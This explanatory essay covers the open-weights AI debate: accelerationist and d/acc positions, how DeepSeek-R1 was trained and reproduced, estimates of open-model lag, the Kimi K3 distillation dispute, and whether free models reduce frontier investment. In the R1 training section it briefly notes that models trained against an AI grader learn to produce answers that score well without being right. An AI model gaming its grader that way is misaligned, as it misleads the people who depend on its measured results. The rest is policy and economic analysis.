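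Money mattered at least as much as grievance. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. OpenAI did not need a movement for open weights. Brockman and Andreessen both opposed strict rules, and the fund would probably have existed even if nobody had criticised open source. Andreessen's firm did, however, sign an open letter defending open weights in 2026.

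### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying useful technology by even a decade does enormous harm, but argued that technology's direction matters as well as its speed. When he had polled his followers about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a random sample, but their answers count against the assumption that people who distrust central power must also want speed.

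Buterin called his own position d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *My techno-optimism* he sorts technologies by whether they help attackers or defenders. Vaccines, secure software and tools for spotting scams help people to protect themselves without waiting for a powerful authority to do it. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, which helped it to survive with very little central power. He argues that society should speed up technologies that favour defence and be slower with those that favour attack, but admits that many are hard to classify.

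He disagrees with e/acc about what has made technology beneficial. He argues that air in Chinese cities became cleaner and the ozone layer began to recover because people chose those goals and governments acted on them, and that a self-running "techno-capital machine" would not have done it. He also takes the danger of extinction seriously, citing a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put it at 5–10% on average. He fears concentrated power as much as Verdon does, reasoning that if 500 employees can serve OpenAI's hundred million customers, a political elite of 500 might use similar technology to control a country.

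Buterin treats models and compute differently. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, was cautious about new regulation but proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Large AI chips would need a signature from several international bodies every week to keep running. The same signature would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and leave their own on. In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Buterin replied that it would be better to prepare an emergency control that could cut available computing power by 90–99% (reported in Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*). Such a control would most affect the companies with the most chips, but it would still be a central veto, which e/acc exists to oppose.

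### Goertzel's open route to a singularity

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, argued for an open route to a singularity long before e/acc. In 2008 he launched OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. In the 2012 paper *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Joel Pitt argued that a large and varied community would notice dangers that a small secret team might miss, and would give a young AGI a broader moral education.

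Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI early so that people would have more time to watch and correct it, a reason most accelerationists do not give. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same AGI design would develop more slowly on the machines of 2012 than on those of twenty years later. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the early stages of recursive self-improvement to go slowly, with close human involvement. Openness was meant to help with both the early start and the slow self-improvement.

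In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace where AI programs from different developers can buy services from one another. He hoped that general intelligence would emerge from a network that no company owned. Neither project has produced a frontier model. The leading systems of late 2026 come from companies with huge private clusters. This is some evidence against his approach, though the reason may only be that those companies had far more money.

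### If one private cluster is the fastest route

In all of these positions, an accelerationist can want both openness and speed without conflict as long as many independent builders are faster than one company. But if the quickest way to a singularity is to give one company as many chips as possible and let it keep its discoveries secret, accelerationists have to choose between the two. Whether concentrated compute is faster is an empirical question, and e/acc's founding texts do not say which aim should take priority.

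In a 2023 interview, Lex Fridman pressed Verdon on this, saying that acceleration can centralise power as well as spread it, and asking about a company that makes a great leap and doesn't reveal how. Verdon replied that he doubted there would be a fast takeoff. He expected "one big exponential" and no "hyperbolic singularity", a phrase that uses "singularity" in its strict mathematical sense.

His case for open models depends heavily on that forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Buterin said that the widening gap Ord describes requires faster-than-exponential growth, because exponential growth leaves the ratio between the leader and its rivals unchanged.

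If open models are always six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as they are. If growth is instead hyperbolic, with capability proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the leader's curve becomes infinite, the leader is 1 + 6/*m* times as capable, where *m* is the number of months left before *T*. That ratio is 1.25 with two years left, 2 with six months left and 7 with one month left. Real growth would hit some limit before it became infinite, but the leader might reach that limit while everyone else was still far below it.

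So Verdon's programme works best if there is no singularity in the mathematical sense.

Verdon's point about resilience is stronger. A single leading project can collapse, as OpenAI nearly did, and an accelerationist might accept slower progress to guard against that. But this trade-off gets worse as the leader's advantage grows. If dispersed developers needed six years to reach some goal, and one private cluster needed three but had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the cluster would have a 73% chance of reaching it in half the time. If the cluster failed, the dispersed developers could still carry on, provided the cluster had not taken all the chips and researchers.

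In spring 2026, Verdon and Buterin debated these questions on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. The summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* associates e/acc with speed and d/acc with worry about concentrated power. That is a narrower e/acc than the one Verdon described in 2023, when he called dispersed power one of the movement's top priorities. Open source and decentralisation were still on the agenda, but a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents them as a matter of who benefits from powerful AI, whereas Verdon had earlier claimed that openness makes progress faster.

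By November Buterin thought that much of the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene had come to favor fast AI development controlled by a few. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a drift towards "accelerationist jingoism", in which people want their own side to build powerful AI first. He sees a more thoughtful version in what Scott Alexander calls Plan C, under which companies that care about safety would race to get as far ahead as possible, pause at the critical point to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that the two versions amount to the same thing in practice, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".

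Alexander is hard to call an accelerationist, because he does not want speed for its own sake. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But Plan C depends on the leading companies keeping a long lead, and every good open-weight release shortens that lead.

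Buterin sympathised with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and said he found it hard to take seriously the complaint that they are "distillation attackers". His remedies, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), include broader access to open-weight models, more widely spread defences and splitting up model weights, presumably so that no single holder could run the most dangerous models alone. He had only medium confidence in any of this.

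## DeepSeek-R1: what one published method did to the pace of research

Verdon's claim that openness speeds progress is hard to test, because nobody can see how the same period would have gone if a published discovery had been kept secret. DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to a test than most releases. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a new kind of model, without explaining how it was trained. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same benchmarks, and published the weights and a detailed account of the training.

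Both are reasoning models, which means that they write out long working before they give an answer.

### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that could continue a piece of text but had no special training in solving problems. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. They told it to put its working before its answer, but showed it no examples of good working. Each round of training had four steps:

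1. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differed.
2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for keeping to the required layout.
3. For each question, the program calculated how far each of the 16 answers scored above or below their average.
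4. It then adjusted the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one adjustment could go.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage", *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is its score. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are right, each right answer's advantage is only about +0.6, so right answers affect the model more when they are rare. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

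DeepSeek had already described the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in a 2024 paper. The usual algorithm, which OpenAI published in 2017, needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of the group of answers, which saves memory and compute. The researchers also did not use another AI model to grade the reasoning, because long training against such a grader tends to produce answers that score well without being right.

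After 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's average score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school pupils, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" were five to seven times as common. The training probably drew out ability the model already had, since V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and Yang's team reach much the same conclusion. The method may therefore do little for a weak base model.

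This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples, after which it scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 further examples raised the score to 79.8%. The table compares R1 with o1 and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, which comes from the same base.

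| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

R1 matched o1 most closely on tasks where a program can score the answers quickly. It improved little on everyday software work, because the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks.

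DeepSeek put the cost of this training at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the base model, V3, though many people have quoted it as the price of R1. When V3 came out, Willison noted DeepSeek's estimate that it had taken 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million to train. The reasoning stage added about 5% to that cost. Neither estimate includes salaries or earlier experiments.

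### Copies within days

The first reproduction took four days. On 24 January Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced TinyZero, in which a model with 3 billion weights learned to solve an arithmetic puzzle by proposing answers, checking them and trying again. The puzzle was simple, but TinyZero showed that the central idea worked outside DeepSeek, at a cost Pan put at under $30.

Later projects were more ambitious. On 28 January Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, announced Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. On 10 February a Berkeley-led team released DeepScaleR, which it built from the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The team raised that model's AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1% for about $4,500. This work required DeepSeek's weights as well as the research findings that had been enough for TinyZero.

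In March, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, the most informative of these projects because it began with a failed attempt to match DeepSeek's results. They applied GRPO to an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and got 30% on the AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same model. They concluded that the R1 paper had left out important details. After several changes, including skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, they reached 50% in half as many training steps, and they published their code and data. The R1 paper was therefore enough for a quick imitation but not for a full reproduction, and other people's publications provided some of the missing details.

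By June, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) could cite DAPO and half a dozen papers on shortening reasoning models' chains of thought. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of R1's weights with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

All these budgets are small because someone else had paid for the base model, so they don't indicate the cost of competing with OpenAI.

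R1's practical use is in more doubt than its influence on research. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became capable of serious programming only in the summer of 2026. That is probably too sweeping, but R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, which limited its uses.

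### What OpenAI's secrecy achieved

OpenAI did not publish its method when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It did say that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model performed better with more training and with more time to reason before answering. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position. Rivals still learned from the announcement that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

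DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's and released the full R1 after 130 days. Alibaba also released a preview in November. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with a broadly similar method. Several well-equipped teams therefore needed about four months or less to reproduce what OpenAI had not explained.

Even four months may overstate how long secrecy delayed DeepSeek. It released V3 only on 26 December 2024, and the main training run for R1-Zero took 198 hours, a little over eight days. If OpenAI had published everything in September, DeepSeek might still have had to wait for a good enough base model.

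Smaller groups probably lost more. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on elaborate methods, such as a second model that graded every step or a search through many branching lines of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both and abandoned them. A university group could not have afforded to rule them out at that scale, so for such groups the most valuable part of the paper may have been learning that a simple method was enough. But Moonshot published an account of k1.5 in the same week, so much of this would have come out without DeepSeek's paper.

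DeepSeek had also depended on other people's openness. GRPO simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, and a 2022 paper by Google researchers had popularised having a model write out its steps. DeepSeek may also have benefited by accident from OpenAI's products, since the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. Chinese developers have repeatedly faced that accusation since.

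### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-model lag is a rough guide to how long closed developers can keep an advantage. Distillation, skilled staff and access to chips also affect the lag, so it does not measure the effect of publication alone.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has the most explicit method for measuring how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

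One of its examples shows why the rule matters. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, had scored 153.5. On those scores alone, Kimi had passed only GPT-5. But the margins of error for Kimi and Gemini overlap widely, so under a more lenient rule the two could count as level, which would shorten the lag by months.

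This probably explains much of the largest disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag at about one year, citing Epoch AI's index from 2025. But in October 2025 Epoch AI used the same index and estimated three months, so different tests can't explain the gap. Epoch AI averaged over almost three years and counted an open model as having caught up when its score was close.

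The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comparing models on 70 short hacking problems and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short problems and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than problems. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

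Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of the longest tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models, Mozilla found a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in less than a year. That forecast is doubtful, because open models can improve quickly by copying closed models only while closed models are ahead.

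Three later measurements also disagree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models judge from photographs whether people have assembled furniture correctly. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of only hacking tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and found that Amazon's Ergo was much further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

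| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | The same index in 2025 | About 1 year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking problems and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
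| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Days to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the lag had narrowed from its earlier measurement of 6 to 10 months, which covered most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. An older Epoch AI estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Comparing figures from different methods can suggest almost any trend.

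A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models from before April 2026. That month, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed models then available. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

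Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its figure for the lag is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, and open-weight models lag behind those by longer than any of these figures.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose a leading laboratory reaches some level of ability in January and its followers reach it in July. If publication brings the followers' date forward to April, the lag halves, but the leader's date doesn't change. An accelerationist who wants the first AI system that can do its own research to arrive sooner should care mainly about the leader's date. R1 is good evidence that publication helps followers, but R1's effect on leaders is much harder to see.

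DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight Alibaba model in two separate ways. Reinforcement learning produced a score of 47% on the AIME, which the DAPO team later tried to match, while training on R1's answers produced 72.6%. Copying was clearly the better method for a follower, but somebody had to build the stronger model first, and copying its answers does not show anyone how to surpass it.

Publication can move the frontier if leading laboratories adopt what others publish, and they do. OpenAI adopted Google's transformer, and since December 2024 it has let customers fine-tune its closed models with direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023. These examples show that ideas flow from open research into closed models, but not how long the companies would have taken to find them on their own.

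There is less evidence about R1. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have contributed to it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after reading the paper that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which suggests that OpenAI learned little about those ideas from it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that R1 was less innovative than the engineering that had made V3 cheap to train. He expected American and Chinese laboratories to apply any of those cost-saving methods they had not already discovered to much larger training runs. If they did, DeepSeek's openness also helped the leading laboratories, but closed laboratories seldom say which methods they have borrowed.

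Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, five weeks after R1 came out. R1-Zero's main run had taken about eight days, so Anthropic would have had time to try DeepSeek's method, but it may equally have finished most of the work before January. The dates alone don't show which happened.

An open release can also affect the leading labs through competition. A week after R1 appeared, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That gave the public new models sooner, but a company can release a finished model earlier without building it any faster.

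Followers could also advance the frontier by overtaking the leaders, but no open-weight model has done so on AISI's tests. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of general ability, and open models held the next four.

The frontier's overall pace also shows no obvious jump after R1. On Epoch AI's index, the leading score rose by 21 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3, and by another 12 between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The pace rose from about 10 points a year to 12 if o3 is dated by its public release in April 2025, but fell from about 12 to 9 if it is dated by its announcement in December 2024. The scores have margins of error of several points, and chip budgets grew enormously over the same period, so published research could easily have sped up progress by a month or two without a visible change in the index.

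## Kimi K3 and the argument that open models slow progress

Publishing R1 helped other developers catch up with OpenAI. But eighteen months later, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, raised the worry that when followers give away models nearly as good as the leaders', the companies that advance the frontier have less money to do it. Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. K3 divides its work among 896 smaller networks and uses 16 at a time, so only about 50 billion weights are active at once.

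K3 came second on one widely used index of model ability and third on another. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind the best closed models and guessed six. He thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. Demand was still high, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days because it had run out of computing capacity.

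### The distillation dispute

A week after the announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American trade with the organisations on it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) took this as a sign that an argument within the Trump administration was over. In *White House*, Stan (2026) reported that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

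One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its written reasoning followed Claude's habits. This suggests distillation, though a model can also pick up such habits from the many Claude answers posted online. Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought its contribution was small at most. He pointed to Moonshot's own design changes, which the company says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous generation, Kimi K2.

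Better evidence that distillation matters came in November, when another company, Z.ai, delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that American companies' improved defences against distillation were part of the reason. If copied answers played only a minor role in training, losing them should not delay a flagship model. But the source was anonymous, and Z.ai did release a smaller upgrade that week.

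The dispute affects the economics of openness as well as fairness, because a developer that relies on distillation and then gives its model away competes with the company whose research it depends on. One that does its own research adds to what everyone knows, and could continue if the leading companies stopped.

*Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, proposed that Congress ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least as they apply to American companies. American open-weight developers obey the leading companies' terms, and some of them learn from Chinese models that have already learned from American ones. Banning the terms would help these developers, but it would also shorten the time in which a leading company has a new capability to itself.

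### The open-weights letter

While officials considered restrictions on Chinese models, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz.

The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch. They expect competition among model developers to lower prices and spread the gains. Customers who hold the weights can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier.

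On safety, the letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They wanted any action against unlawful copying to be narrow, because developers also use distillation for legitimate work. Open weights are of little use without compute, but the signatories did not say how much compute they wanted or who should pay for it.

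Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic did not. Nvidia then launched an alliance to promote open models for defence against hackers, but said the world needed closed models too.

The letter's point about dependence on suppliers had more force because paying customers had recently lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks after a US government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts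 Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the British government began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country, partly because of the Fable order. But open weights protect users only against losing the version they already have. A company that needs Moonshot's next model still depends on Moonshot to publish it and on the Chinese government to allow it.

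The signatories wanted the public to judge American leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy. They did not argue that open weights would make the most capable models arrive sooner. They also advised organisations to keep frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everything else. Customers who take that advice will spend less on the closed models whose revenue pays for frontier research.

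### Ball's argument

Dean Ball had raised this problem a week before the letter. He had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) copied in full, he praised K3 but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that accelerationists liked them. He suspected they did because no government can effectively control a model once its weights are public. He wrote that open-weight models ultimately "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like chips and data centres.

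Ball gave little explanation of the mechanism. Lambert, who supports open models, thought he was right and filled in some of the steps. Together, their argument has four premises:

1. Developers pay for frontier research out of profits, or with money from investors who expect profits later.
2. When an equally good model is free, customers stop paying a premium for a closed one, and the profits disappear.
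3. Investors then put less money into the next generation of models.
4. Progress at the frontier slows, unless the state pays for it.

"Progress" here means how soon the most capable model arrives. Ball could be right that open models delay this even if they also speed the use of AI in ordinary businesses, as Lambert thinks they do. The argument is also more about weights than research findings, since a developer can publish a method without giving away the finished model. For example, one of K3's main design features builds on methods that academic researchers helped develop and published in 2024, and Lambert notes that several companies' models now use related designs.

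Onusoz, who shared the post, replied sarcastically that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. Onusoz overlooks the difference between sharing methods and sharing weights, but identifies a benefit that Ball left out. Mowshowitz thinks open releases were important in speeding up the frontier in the past because others could build on them. But he expects that lost revenue would outweigh this benefit if governments required all frontier models to be open.

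### Where the money for frontier research comes from

Anthropic's finances support the first premise. Kahn reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. That is about twenty times its annual revenue, based on the most recent figure from that month, $47 billion a year. Investors pay that much only if they expect far larger profits later, and such expectations can change quickly.

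Other developers have different sources of money. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their existing businesses. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Nvidia invested $5 billion in July in Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. A chipmaker can profit from frontier research even if the resulting model earns nothing, as long as people buy chips to run it.

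So lower profits from selling models would not end frontier research. They would most hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the best models in July 2026. Lambert ranked Moonshot's K3 above the public models of Google and Meta, which suggests that their money from other businesses had not been enough to put them ahead.

### What a lead of some months is worth

The second premise depends on the open model being free and equally good. K3's weights are free, but running them costs money. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 tends to write more before it reaches an answer, and if it needs twice as many output tokens as Sol for the same task, its output costs just as much. On one word-puzzle benchmark, K3 cost more to run than Fable 5.

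K3 was also not as good as the leading models when it came out. By the time an open-weight developer matches a closed model, that model has been earning money for months.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month, after running costs, until an open rival appears and the earnings stop. The developer needs a five-month lead to break even. With a six-month lead it makes a profit of $2 billion, and with a four-month lead it loses the same amount. Losing two months therefore turns a profitable model into one that investors would not have funded.

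The sums are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that earnings fall to zero. If the model kept earning $500 million a month from customers who preferred to stay, a four-month lead would be enough, because the remaining $2 billion would come in over the next four months. Other closed developers can also end the lead. If one of them releases a better model after three months, an open rival released in the fourth has much less revenue to take away.

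Rising development costs would strengthen Ball's argument unless revenue grew as fast. If the next model costs $20 billion and still earns $2 billion a month, its developer needs a ten-month lead to recover that cost. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly so far, reaching an annual pace of $65 billion by August, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025.

Stratechery gives another reason to doubt that profits would vanish. It compares AI to a commodity such as oil, which all suppliers sell at the same price. Suppose three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The first supplier makes a profit of $100, the second makes $50, and the third breaks even. Stratechery expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be like the first supplier, because they have months to make each level of ability cheaper to run before anyone else offers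 it.

These profits do not subtract the cost of research, and the market price does not reflect it either. If each supplier had spent $80 on research, only the first would still make a profit. On this model, competition from cheap alternatives might leave only the developer with the lowest running costs at the frontier. That would be awkward for people who support open weights because they fear concentrated power.

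Stratechery also points out that AI was not yet a commodity in July 2026. Customers wanted more AI than the leading companies had the chips to supply, so prices were far above running costs. While the shortage lasts, a cheaper rival takes few sales from them. A better test of the second premise will come when there is enough compute to meet demand.

### How investors responded

Investors did react to K3. Mowshowitz records that Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day and Nvidia's a little over 2%. Share prices had also fallen sharply after R1 came out, but sixteen months later investors valued Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars.

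Anthropic's higher revenue figure came out about three weeks after K3's weights were due, too soon to show much about K3's effect. The May valuation is better evidence because investors had by then seen a series of strong open-weight models and still expected closed models to make enormous profits. Moonshot also planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months, so giving away weights had not put off its own investors. So far, open models do not appear to have reduced investment at the frontier, though nobody knows how much more the closed developers would have raised without them.

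Capital spending could also rise while spending on frontier research falls. If cheap models lead more businesses to use AI, demand will grow for the chips that run them, and Moonshot's shortage in July is an example of this demand. Nvidia can therefore welcome competition that worries its customers. More data centres would not necessarily bring a singularity closer, since their owners could use every chip to serve existing models.

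Evidence from the bond market is harder to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) measures how yields on American government bonds (the interest rates investors earn) changed around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point for the median closed model and rose by about the same amount for the median open one. A regression that allowed for overlapping periods and the general trend in yields gave slightly larger differences.

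In standard economic theory, people who expect to be much richer save less today, which raises interest rates. The rise would then mean that investors expected open releases to increase growth, the opposite of what Ball's argument might suggest. But people also have little reason to save if they expect a catastrophe, so the rise could reflect fear. Björkegren offers a third explanation, that companies borrow money to build their own systems around open models.

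Other results from his study bear more directly on Ball's claim. Public forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved similarly around open and closed releases, so forecasters did not seem to treat open models as a cause of delay. Björkegren also found weak evidence that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, which is consistent with the second premise. He warns that the data are few and that something else may explain the pattern. All the releases he studied came before K3, and the open models were generally further from the frontier than the closed ones.

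The blogger continuouswritting argued in *Open-source communism* that Google and Microsoft created programming languages anyone can use for free and still had no trouble raising money. The comparison shows that a company can give one product away and earn money from others built around it. But a programming language costs far less to create than a frontier model, and Google never relied on selling languages.

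### If the state has to pay

Ball concluded his argument by predicting that a world dominated by open-weight models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. He said that self-described accelerationists had lobbied him, while he was in government, for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would train models there at subsidised rates and then give them away.

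If Ball's account is accurate, some accelerationists already accepted that the market would not pay for the open models they wanted. That would be an uncomfortable position for a movement whose founders trusted markets so much. But Ball did not name the people who lobbied him, and a subsidy for start-ups is much less than state control of the whole industry. Chipmakers and companies with other businesses could pay for at least some of the development of open models. China's leading open-weight developers are companies with private customers, although, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they also receive state investment and subsidised compute.

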